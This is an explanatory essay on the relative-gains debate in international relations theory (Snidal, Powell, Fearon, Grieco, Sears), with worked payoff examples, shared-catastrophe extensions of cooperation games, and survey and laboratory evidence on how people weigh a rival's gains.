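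The three-state example has the same weakness. Suppose a share w of A's worry is about B and the rest is about C. The deal is then worth 3 − 5wr to A, which may refuse if w is above 0.6. If 90% of A's worry is about B, A refuses once r passes about 0.67, close to the threshold of 0.6 without C. The result depends on how many states A fears, and there are many it doesn't fear.

C also helped only because the deal left it out. If C signs too and gains 5 like B, the average is 5 again and A is back at 3 − 5r. Having more states may therefore not make a treaty easier to agree on if it benefits all of them, as treaties against shared dangers often do. Snidal thought that relative gains might still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter much more than the rest. In the example, A would reject B's offer but accept the same terms from a C that it did not fear.

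### When a lead can pay for a war

The number of rivals does not explain why A should care about their gains. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) tries to derive this concern instead of assuming it. The states in his model care only about their own gains, so their r is zero. Their situation varies, especially how much they would lose by fighting.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the approach by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they attribute the monopolist's higher prices to its market, not to greater greed. In Powell's view, neorealists and neoliberals instead explained differences in states' behaviour by making different assumptions about what states want. The post adds that anarchy cannot explain why states'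 concern about relative gains varies, because anarchy is always present.

Some invented numbers illustrate Powell's reasoning. A and B each hold territory worth 10. The deal would bring A 3 and B 5, which they keep whatever happens later. After that, either can start a war in which the winner takes all the territory, worth 20. Equally strong states each have a 50% chance of winning, and each unit by which one side is ahead adds 10 percentage points to its chance. War reduces each side's payoff by c.

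Without the deal, the two are equal. An attacker expects half of 20, less the cost of the war, which is worse than the 10 it already has, so neither attacks.

If they sign, B is 2 ahead and would win a war 70% of the time. B can expect 14 − c from territory if it attacks and 10 if it keeps the peace, so it does better by attacking whenever c is below 4. A can foresee this. It would expect 6 − c from territory in a war, plus 3 from the deal, for a total of 9 − c, which is less than the 10 it has if it refuses.

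| Cost of war to each side | What B expects from territory if it attacks | A's total if it signs | A's total if it refuses | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 10 | Refuse |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 10 | Refuse |
| 5 | 9 | 13 | 10 | Sign |

A never cares about B's payoff for its own sake. The weight r summarizes A's circumstances and changes when they do. An observer who saw only the first two refusals would conclude that A's r must be above 0.6, but might think A indifferent to B's gains after seeing only the last case.

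B loses from this as well. At a cost of 3, B would get 15 if both signed and kept the peace, and 16 on average if it signed and attacked. Because A foresees the attack, it refuses to sign, and B gets only 10. B would gladly promise not to attack, but A can't trust the promise because B would gain by breaking it once it had the lead. Fearon therefore classes the relative-gains problem as one of credible commitment, the same kind of problem as the fear of cheating.

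In this example, a lead of L units raises B's expected winnings by 2L, so B stays peaceful as long as L is no more than half the cost of war. If war costs 3, A can safely accept a gap of up to 1.5. B only has to hand over a quarter of a unit, making the split 3.25 to 4.75, so that A can sign. This strengthens Fearon's doubt, because a fairly small transfer should often be enough, unless B cannot hand back what it gained or the two cannot agree how large the gap is.

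Keohane and Martin conclude more generally that concern about relative gains depends on the number of major powers and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. Fearon's later model, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, has a similar limit. In the model, two states arm against attack, and their weapons also affect how they settle other disputes. They can cooperate by restraining their military competition, but only up to what Fearon calls the war constraint.

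A gap that is harmless today can still matter if it grows. John Matthews's *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) attributes the problem to relative gains that accumulate. In the example, suppose war costs 9, almost as much as all of A's territory is worth. B won't attack with a lead of 2, or even of 4. But if the two renew the deal every year, B's lead is 2 after the first year, 4 after the second and 6 after the third. With a lead of 6, B is certain to win and expects 11 from war, compared with 10 from peace. B gained this decisive advantage through an agreement that looked safe each time A renewed it.

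If the lead grows only while the deal lasts, A can sign for two years and then leave. This is a problem for the neoliberal advice to lengthen the shadow of the future, since A would accept a short agreement but refuse a permanent one. The problem is worse if the lead keeps growing after the deal ends, for instance because the profits from one generation of a product pay for research on the next. Suppose the lead doubles every year even without further deals, from 2 to 4 to 8. Leaving after the first year won't stop the growth, so A has to refuse at the start, when the gap is still too small to be a threat.

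Territory can work in the same way. In a 1997 conference paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon considered two states that bargain repeatedly over land, where the current division sets each side's military odds in the next round. A mountain pass, for example, is worth more than its grazing because whoever holds it bargains from a stronger position next time. Civil wars are an extreme case, since a faction that breaks a power-sharing agreement and seizes the government may be able to destroy its opponents or weaken them permanently.

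### The 1993 exchange

Grieco did not accept that these models had refuted the realist case. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), he objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument rather than confront it. He found Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

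Snidal answered with an additional proof meant to show that his central result, that the effect fades as the number of states grows, does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. The proof is a strong reply to a complaint about the mathematics, but it is less help to a government that wants to know whether it faces many rivals or one, as the example with w suggests.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later challenged the result on other grounds, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now come mostly from the breakup of old ones. Suppose A and B each have an economy of 100, and the deal adds 3 to A and 5 to B. Then B splits into two countries of 50, which gain 2.5 each. If A compares gains in units, it now gains more than either of them, and the deal is worth 3 − 2.5r to A. If A compares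 percentages, it still falls behind both, growing by 3% while they grow by 5%, and the deal is still worth 3 − 5r. Mosher found that under many conditions an increase in the number of states leaves the obstacle in place, and he used this to make predictions about the breakup of the Soviet Union and the merging of states in the European Union.

The right measure probably depends on what the two halves do next. If they keep a joint army, A still faces what is in effect one rival. If they fall out, each has to keep troops facing the other, so A can worry less than either measure implies.

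Powell replied to Grieco by defending the use of different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. He and Snidal both presented their work as part of a context-sensitive theory that borrows from realism and neoliberalism. The reply sounds conciliatory, but Powell and Grieco still disagree about something observable. Grieco holds that k is above zero even between allies and that old enmity raises it. If Powell is right, A should stop caring about the gap when no lead B could win would make an attack worthwhile, even if the two were once enemies. A government that knowingly gave up income to hold back an ally it could not imagine fighting would be good evidence for Grieco. The US-Japan trade disputes come close, but Washington gave up little in them.

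### Telling relative gains from other obstacles

Governments seldom explain honestly why they refuse an agreement. An American official who disliked the terms of an arms treaty could always say that it couldn't be monitored, and Fearon thinks military objections to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) of 1972 were often of this kind. Outsiders therefore have to infer the motive from what a government does when conditions change. Four signs can help them do so, though each can mislead on its own.

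A state that refuses an agreement because of relative gains should keep refusing even when each side can check that the other is complying. If it fears only cheating, good verification should persuade it to agree. Satellites provided that verification for SALT I by letting each superpower count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. The negotiators still argued about which missiles to count and at what relative levels, so cheating can't have been the main obstacle by then. Their argument might still have been ordinary bargaining rather than concern about relative gains.

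If relative gains are blocking a deal, the dispute should also be over shares. A accepts that the deal would work and that both sides would benefit, but objects to how much B would get. This is a weak sign, because the division problem produces the same complaint. Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades, and both have forgone trade, investment and aid as a result. The fact that each wants the islands could explain the stalemate on its own.

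Rebalancing the terms should win acceptance. Moving from 3 against 5 to 4 against 4 satisfies a fearful A, but it would also please a greedy one, because A's own share rises. States may also prefer even terms for a reason unrelated to rank. In Fearon's model, lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce because the side with the smaller share has less to lose by breaking them. With a temptation of 4 and a punishment of 2, a state that gets 3 from cooperation keeps its word if d is at least 0.5, while a state that gets 2.5 needs a d of at least 0.75.

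A better test is to cut B's share and leave A's unchanged. Suppose the offer changes from 3 for A and 5 for B to 3 each, with B's other 2 units going to charity. A greedy A gains nothing from the change, and if A's r is zero, the change makes it no more likely to keep its word. A government whose r is above 0.6 would refuse the original deal but accept the new one. Real negotiators rarely discard gains, but they do sometimes limit what one side may do with them, for instance by restricting the military use of a shared technology. If A stops refusing when B accepts such a restriction, and A gets nothing extra, A was probably worried about B's gains.

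A failed attempt at rebalancing is harder to interpret. Fearon allows for a government that is unsure how the gains will turn out and dislikes risk. Suppose a deal is even on average, but is equally likely to end at 6 against 2 or 2 against 6, and war costs 3. Whoever comes out ahead will attack, so A expects a total of either 21 or 1. The average of 11 beats the 10 it has without a deal, but a cautious government may well refuse every such split. Rebalancing may also take a long time. Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation"), modelled governments that choose who negotiates for them. However much the governments cared about relative gains, repeated talks could reach an outcome that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. When they cared a lot, though, each round brought little progress, and they had little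 incentive to renegotiate.

Finally, the refusal should weaken when war becomes too destructive to fight. This prediction comes from Powell, and it can help distinguish fear from resentment. A leader who resents an unequal split will refuse 3 against 5 and accept 3 against 3, just as a frightened one will, but the resentment should be as strong when B cannot attack as when B has an army on the border. The best evidence would be the same two governments facing much the same offer before and after a change in how destructive war would be, such as when one side acquires nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. Such cases are rare, and other things usually change at the same time. The American oil embargo on Japan is a partial example in the opposite direction, since Washington restricted the trade as war came closer, though it was also trying to make Japan leave China.

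## Can a danger to everyone outweigh the fear of a rival?

On neorealism's own premises, a danger that could ruin both states should make them worry less about relative gains, because a lead is no use to a state that a pandemic or nuclear war has destroyed. If only joint action can reduce such a danger, the wish to survive gives each state a reason to cooperate with its rival as well as to fear it.

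A government whose basic aim is survival cannot care only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. If A's r were 1, so that only the gap counted, A would be indifferent between both countries prospering, at 100 each, and both being destroyed, at −100 each, since the gap is 0 either way. It would even prefer −97 for itself and −98 for B to shared prosperity, because the gap would then be 1 in its favor.

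Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, took the argument furthest. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) wrote about human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. He wanted security policy to protect humankind as a whole, and warned that treating these dangers as national security matters could make them worse. His 2021 article *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* argued that states still rely on armies and the balance of power, although these can no longer protect them from humanity's means of destruction. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, summarises the lesson as "national survival requires humanity's survival".

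That is true, but national survival also requires not being conquered. When a government can lower one of these dangers only by raising the other, the slogan doesn't help it choose.

### Waltz on global problems

Waltz thought that arguments of this kind confuse needing something with being able to get it. "Necessities do not create possibilities," he wrote in *Theory of International Politics*. The book considers pollution, poverty, population and proliferation, problems that many writers in the 1970s expected to make governments cooperate. Waltz accepted that these problems call for global solutions, but pointed out that no global agency exists to provide them.

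Waltz compared the situation to a run on a bank. Each depositor knows that the bank will stay solvent if most people leave their money in it. But a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first, because leaving the money in out of public spirit would mean losing it without saving the bank. Waltz argued that it is likewise useless to tell a government to put the world's interest above its own, because a government that does so alone harms itself without changing the outcome.

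He was a little more hopeful about the strongest states. He thought that the larger a state's share of the world's power, the more it will treat common problems as its own, even if it has to contribute more than its share to deal with them. Two superpowers were therefore more likely to manage such problems than five or six great powers. Snidal's result weighs against this, because concern about relative gains is strongest when there are only two rivals. Two superpowers may therefore have ample means to protect against a shared danger but find it hard to agree to do so.

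### A shared loss in the assurance game

The survival argument is about what states have reason to do, and Waltz's reply is about whether they will manage to do it. A small extension of the assurance game can test both. The extension is an illustration and is not taken from any published work.

The original game gives each side 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 1. Now suppose that any defection, by either side, sets off a disaster that costs both of them L. With L at 7, the payoffs are:

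| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | −6, −4 |
| **A defects** | −4, −6 | −5, −5 |

A still subtracts r times B's payoff from its own. If both cooperate, A's result is 4 − 4r. If A alone defects, its result is (3 − L) − r(1 − L). Cooperation is stable, meaning that neither side gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, as long as

r ≤ (1 + L)/(3 + L).

Without a disaster, rivals can keep an agreement only if the weight each puts on the gap between them is at most one third. That limit rises to 0.8 when the loss to each side, L, is 7 and to 0.98 when L is 97, so a grave enough danger can hold even bitter rivals to an agreement. The limit never reaches 1, because a state that cares only about the gap ignores any loss that both sides suffer equally.

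Waltz has a point too. However large L is, mutual defection also remains stable. If B is going to defect, the disaster will happen anyway, and A does better to defect as well and lose a little less. So A must have some confidence in B before it cooperates. The probability it needs to assign to B's cooperating is at least

(1 + r) / [(1 − r)(2 + L)].

| Shared loss L | Highest r at which cooperation is stable | Confidence A needs in B when r is 0.25 |
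|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 19% |
| 97 | 0.98 | 2% |

The need for a solution makes one easier to reach, though, as Waltz said, it doesn't guarantee one. Two governments that expect ruin if either defects need very little trust in each other to cooperate.

Few real dangers follow so surely from a single broken promise. If a defection brings on the disaster only with probability p, the expected loss is p × L, and this takes the place of L in the formulas. For a loss of 97, the limit on r falls quickly as the disaster becomes less likely:

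| Chance that defection brings disaster | Highest r at which cooperation is stable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 |

At 1%, an enormous loss raises the limit only from a third to a half, and at 0.1% it hardly matters. The figure that counts is the one governments believe, which may be badly wrong.

The result also assumes that one defector is enough to cause the disaster. If the disaster strikes only when both defect, A can defect safely while B cooperates, and will want to whenever r is above one third, however large L is. The two are then playing chicken, and each would prefer to leave the effort to the other.

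The model also makes cooperation look harder than it should by assuming that A gains from B's losses in the disaster. With r at 0.5 and L at 97, A counts B's loss as a gain of 48.5 units, which offsets half of A's own loss of 97. A state that wants a lead only for its safety would not count B's loss as a gain. If A leaves B's loss out of its calculation, the limit on r becomes (1 + L)/3, which reaches 1 when L is 2. A 97-unit disaster then keeps every state cooperating if defecting raises the disaster's probability by a little over 2 percentage points.

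The survival argument is very strong if states want relative gains only for protection, and much weaker if they also value being ahead for its own sake.

### Weighing two dangers

Powell derived concern about relative gains from the danger of attack, and a similar derivation works here, without any r. An agreement may make a catastrophe less likely and, at the same time, make it more likely that the rival will one day dominate. A government that wants to keep its expected losses as low as possible should then cooperate when

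(cut in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of domination) × (cost of domination).

Suppose a treaty would cut state A's chance of extinction from 10% to 6% but raise its chance of domination by its rival B from 5% to 10%. Let the harm of extinction be 100. If A thinks domination would be half as bad as extinction, the treaty reduces its expected harm from extinction by 4 and increases its expected harm from domination by 2.5, so A signs. If A thinks domination would be 90% as bad, the increase is 4.5 and A refuses. A would be indifferent at 80%. Two governments could therefore agree about every probability and still make opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad domination would be.

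In 1958, during the Cold War, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated this question in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell held that if the only alternative was a war that would end human life, worldwide Communist rule would be the lesser evil, since people can outlast a tyranny. Hook thought a free society should risk war rather than submit, and denied that survival justified every sacrifice.

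The disagreement is partly about facts. If B's rule would end within a generation or two, it would be far less bad than extinction, but if B could make its rule permanent, the difference would be smaller. The comparison also depends on who is making it. A dictator whom B would hang loses about as much from defeat as from the end of the world, while most of the dictator's subjects would survive a defeat. A government may therefore refuse a treaty that its people, with the same information, would want.

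Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions whether survival is a self-evident goal of international politics, given that in the thermonuclear age it has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence already behave as the two-risks condition describes, since they accept some chance of mutual destruction in return for a lower chance of attack or coercion. They may misjudge these chances, but they do not put avoiding catastrophe above everything else.

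Even a government that thinks subjugation by a rival is as bad as extinction should still sign a treaty that cuts the chance of extinction by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of subjugation by 1. The choice is hard when a treaty lowers one risk about as much as it raises the other.

### When the rival still comes first

A danger that seems remote or doubtful has a small p, as in the early years of the atomic bomb. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses the bomb to explain how states adopt an extremely dangerous technology and then cannot get rid of it. According to an online summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity or called for extraordinary measures. Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the danger,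 and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, social arrangements had formed around the weapons that made them hard to give up.

A danger can also be small in any one year but grave over a century. If nuclear deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a leader in office for four years would face a risk of about 4%, while the risk over a hundred years would be 63%. Each government might find the risk worth taking, since it enjoys most of the benefits of deterrence while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. The summary applies the same reasoning to spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Governments might keep emitting greenhouse gases while the sulphates held temperatures down, until a war or a pandemic interrupted the spraying and temperatures soared.

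Surveys during and since the Cold War have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, but that most don't name it as one of their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. A state that cared nothing about relative gains might neglect a remote danger just as badly, so neglect alone is poor evidence that relative gains got in the way.

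Rivalry matters more directly when the harm would fall unequally. In the model, if the disaster costs A and B different amounts, the highest r at which A still cooperates is

(1 + A's loss)/(3 + B's loss).

If both states would lose 7 without cooperation, A cooperates as long as r, its concern for relative gains, is no higher than 0.8. If A would lose 7 and B would lose 17, that limit drops to 0.4. B has more to lose and would cooperate whatever its own r, so A is the state likely to walk away, and it can use B's willingness to demand better terms.

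One side may also have to give up more than the other to prevent the danger. Suppose the danger threatens each side with a loss of 7, and cooperation is worth 3 to A and 5 to B because A has to give up more. A then cooperates only if its r is at most 0.64. If the expected loss is only 0.97, as with a 1% chance of losing 97, the limit falls to about 0.2. When the danger is small, the problem is therefore almost the same as the unequal deal from the start of the debate.

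Cooperation is hardest when the dangerous thing is also a source of power. A country that gives up a refrigerant that harms the atmosphere can still defend itself, but a state that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it may lose everything it has. The model can represent this by having a lone defector take an extra 5 from its partner, which leaves the defector with 8 and the partner with −4 before any disaster. With a certain loss of 7, cooperation is stable only up to an r of 0.2, a quarter of the earlier limit. With a 1% chance of a loss of 97, even a state with an r of zero would defect, because it expects about 7 from defecting and only 4 from cooperating.

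The timing of the dangers also matters. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of a catastrophe thirty years from now by 4 percentage points, but raise the chance that B dominates A three years from now by 2 points. If A counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of 50, the treaty's expected benefit is 4 and its expected harm is 1. But if A values each year at 0.9 of the one before, the benefit is worth only about 0.17 today and the harm about 0.73, so A refuses. Even a patient government may give the later danger less weight, because a state that its rival conquers in year three will not exist in year thirty. Its people probably will, so a government that wants to save the state may decide differently from one that wants to save its people.

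### Sears's explanation

Sears's account of why great powers have failed to treat threats to humanity as overriding centres on the question of whose survival counts. He set it out in a dissertation he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*). His account builds on *securitization theory*, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s. In this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares that it threatens the existence of something valuable and the relevant audience accepts this. Measures that would normally be unthinkable then become acceptable.

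How deadly something is does not determine whether a state treats it as a security threat. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's work to AI policy, gives the example of a coal plant near a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If a missile fired from the same place killed five people, the neighbour would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

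The thing under threat is usually a state, but Buzan and Wæver used *macrosecuritization* for cases in which it is something larger, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. For Sears, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger.

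Sears thought this happens because two ways of describing the danger compete. One presents the bomb or the virus as a threat to humanity, which calls for mutual restraint. The other presents a rival that may get the bomb first as a threat to the nation, which calls for staying ahead. According to the dissertation's abstract, reproduced in the online tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, three conditions determine which description prevails among the great powers: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups that argue over security, and leaders' beliefs about threats. When these conditions favour the national description, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger itself.

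The two-risks condition gives a way to read his account. An unstable distribution of power makes domination look more likely. Armed forces and weapons laboratories can influence whose estimates a leader hears, and the leader's own beliefs determine the remaining estimates. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that describing a technology in national terms can be self-fulfilling, because leaders who think supremacy in it is essential to their state's survival will race for it even if no real competitor exists.

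Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He also surveyed a wider set of ten cases. According to the same essay, efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons were at least partial successes. The failures included efforts on the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming and biodiversity loss.

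Like Waltz, Sears started from the fact that no world authority can act for humanity, so protecting it depends on the great powers. He used an unusual definition of a great power, a state able to destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and counted only China, Russia and the United States. Unlike Waltz, he thought that agreement among them could be enough. He was less hopeful in another paper, which suggested that intelligent species may generally acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build the political structures to prevent it. That would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other intelligent species.

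Belfield, who admired the work, doubted some of the classifications. He found it odd to count the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought Sears could have included the superpowers' 1972 limits on anti-ballistic missiles as an example of great-power agreement. Both objections matter because the sample is small. Four of the ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are not ten independent trials.

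It is also hard to tell cause from effect. If rivalry produces the national description, then the description explains little by itself, and a neorealist could accept most of Sears's account while ignoring everything in it about language. Sears partly concedes this by listing the distribution of power among his conditions. The biological weapons case doesn't settle the matter, since the United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and may have lost little by giving them up. To show that descriptions matter, one would need two disputes with similar rivals and similar weapons, in which officials talked about the danger differently before anyone knew the outcome. Otherwise, one might infer that the national description prevailed just because cooperation failed.

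Other explanations of the same failures rely less on rivalry. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that every attempt to have nuclear weapons and climate change treated as threats to all humanity has failed so far. They look for the reason in how people think about time, since calling a danger existential means saying that humanity's time may run out. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, attributes some of the nuclear powers' unwillingness to disarm to *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. If having the bomb is part of how a country sees itself, its government may keep the bomb even when no rival would gain much from its disarming. The article on the bomb and technological lock-in builds on Sears but puts more weight on early doubt and on the low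 yearly risk. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies. For example, reassurance about a rival would do little for a public that thinks the danger lies in the distant future.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the remedy more than to the diagnosis. They point out that a threat is usually direct and pressing, while a risk may be uncertain and far off. If governments treat every serious risk to humanity as an emergency, the emergency could last indefinitely. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing. They also doubt that anyone can speak for humanity from a neutral standpoint. The habits of security policy developed around sovereign states, and the strongest state may present its own interests as everyone's.

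Sears shared some of this unease. Belfield quotes him asking who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitting that his own work had papered over differences. But the objection is most damaging in the setting he studied, where great powers fear each other. Suppose A proposes to protect the world from some technology, with A's inspectors in charge and A's laboratories exempt. The proposal could substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe while making it much more likely that A will dominate B. B could believe everything A says about the danger and still have good reason to refuse.

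## How do people weigh a rival's gains in experiments and surveys?

When a government rejects a treaty, outsiders can seldom tell whether it cares a great deal about its rival's gains, doubts the danger, or wants better terms. Experimenters can more easily measure how much ordinary people care about a rival's gains, by changing only what the rival gets and seeing how people's answers change.

### Trade surveys

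David Rousseau asked students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. Each person read about Russia, China, Japan or Canada. More people supported the deal with Russia or Canada than the deal with China or Japan. This does not fit Grieco's expectation that old enmity raises k, since Japan had been an American ally for half a century and Russia the main adversary for most of that time. But *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek 2022) points out that Rousseau varied the partner and not the size of its gain, so his results can't show whether people disliked the unequal deal or disliked trading with a particular country.

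Rousseau also reported, in *Motivations for Choice* (2002), that people often don't stick to one rule. Some wanted equal shares. Others compared the two sides' results when they stood to gain, but looked only at their own when they stood to lose. If people also look only at their own losses in a shared catastrophe, cooperation becomes much easier, as it did in the shared-loss model once A stopped counting B's losses as gains.

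In a 2001 study, Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro varied both the trading partner and the division of the gains. Many of their American respondents reasoned like neorealists, and most favoured restricting trade when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy country.

In a larger test, *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) surveyed a national sample of Americans in October 2013 and questioned 2,350 of them again that December. Each person read about a trade policy that would create American jobs and destroy jobs in the partner country, do the reverse, or create jobs in both. Someone who cared about relative gains would prefer the partner to lose jobs, but on average the respondents showed no such preference. Their support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one of the two conditions in which Americans gained jobs and 2.74 in the other, a difference that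 could easily be due to chance.

People who scored below the median on *social dominance orientation*, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, liked the policy better when both countries gained, while people above the median liked it better when the partner lost. The half of the sample who thought that trade helps other countries' employment at America's expense also preferred the partner to lose. An average r of about zero can therefore hide many people with a positive r and others who value a foreigner's gain. Republicans supported the policy more than Democrats did when the partner lost jobs, and Democrats supported it more when both sides gained, so the weight that a government's voters put on relative gains may change with the party in power.

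Mutz and Kim also found that people thought the United States gained less when its partner gained too, even though the number of American jobs was the same. So a person who says a deal is bad for America may be reacting to what the other side gets.

Yeung and Quek saw a flaw in the comparison. When a partner loses jobs, people who care about relative gains are pleased that it falls behind, but many people dislike seeing it suffer, and the two reactions might cancel out. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Some read a proposal to lift import limits, which would benefit both countries. Others read a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the other side. Half of each group also read that the other side's gains or losses would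 be significantly greater than the American gains. Everyone rated their proposal from 0 to 6.

| Proposal | Partner | Average support without the extra information | Average support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift limits, so both gain | China | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Lift limits, so both gain | "Country X" | 4.89 | 4.59 |
| Impose limits, so the partner loses | China | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits, so the partner loses | "Country X" | 3.38 | 2.58 |

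When both sides gained, support for the deal fell by 0.71 if China would gain more. That was more than twice the drop for the unnamed country, as Grieco would expect, but the samples were small enough that a difference this large between the two drops would appear by chance about one time in ten. Average support for the deal with China still stayed above the midpoint of 3. This fits Grieco's formula at a moderate k better than his rule that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more.

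The lower half of the table is harder to explain with Mearsheimer's version, if one applies it to the public. Someone who mainly wanted to get ahead of China would welcome larger Chinese losses, but support fell by 0.57 when people learned of them.

### Games with a shared loss

None of these surveys included a danger to both sides. To study such a danger, Manfred Milinski and colleagues created a *collective-risk game*, described in 2008 in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each group had six students, who received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the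 target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

A player who paid a fair share of the target, €20, kept the other €20 for certain if the group reached it. A player who paid nothing, and so made the group miss the target, kept €40 only if the loss did not occur. That was worth €4 on average when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk were better off accepting it than paying to remove it, so their result is not really a failure of cooperation. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups missed the target although reaching it was worth five times as much as missing it. Waltz's point applies here, since a player who expects the others to fall short does best to stop paying.

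Rivalry should make the target harder to reach. The following extension is an illustration that the experimenters did not test. Suppose a player subtracts r times the others' average payoff from their own, and the other five have each paid €20. Paying the last €20 is worth 20 − 20r, and paying nothing is worth (1 − p) × (40 − 20r) on average, where p is the chance of losing everything. The player does at least as well by paying whenever

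p ≥ 1 / (2 − r).

| r | Least chance of loss at which a player pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.89 | 90% |

Players who care a great deal about finishing ahead of the others should still cooperate when the risk of catastrophe is 90%, but at 50% any concern with rank is enough to end cooperation.

Later versions added something like countries. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let people choose representatives to play for them, then re-elect them or vote them out after each game. Voters tended to pick selfish players, who kept paying less than their share. Fairer players made up most of the shortfall, and everyone gained, but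 the selfish representatives and their voters gained the most. The fair players in effect accepted 3 against 5 because the alternative was to lose their money, and because nobody could use the extra winnings to attack them.

### Known and unknown thresholds

In the shared-loss model, p is the chance that one side's defection brings on the disaster, not the chance of disaster itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, show how much this difference matters. In their experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was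 binding.

In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in a fourth, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel set the unknown values after the players bought their chips.

| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
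| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation broke down when players did not know at what point the disaster would start, but not knowing how bad it would be did no harm. In both failures with full information, a single player had paid far less than they had pledged.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and each of the ten players is on course to buy 15. Those 15 chips cost a player €6, but a player who buys none makes the group miss the threshold and loses €15, so everyone has a good reason to pay. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip pays another €0.05, but it costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so each wants the others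 to buy it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The disaster is equally large in both cases, but skipping one chip makes it certain in the first and only one percentage point more likely in the second.

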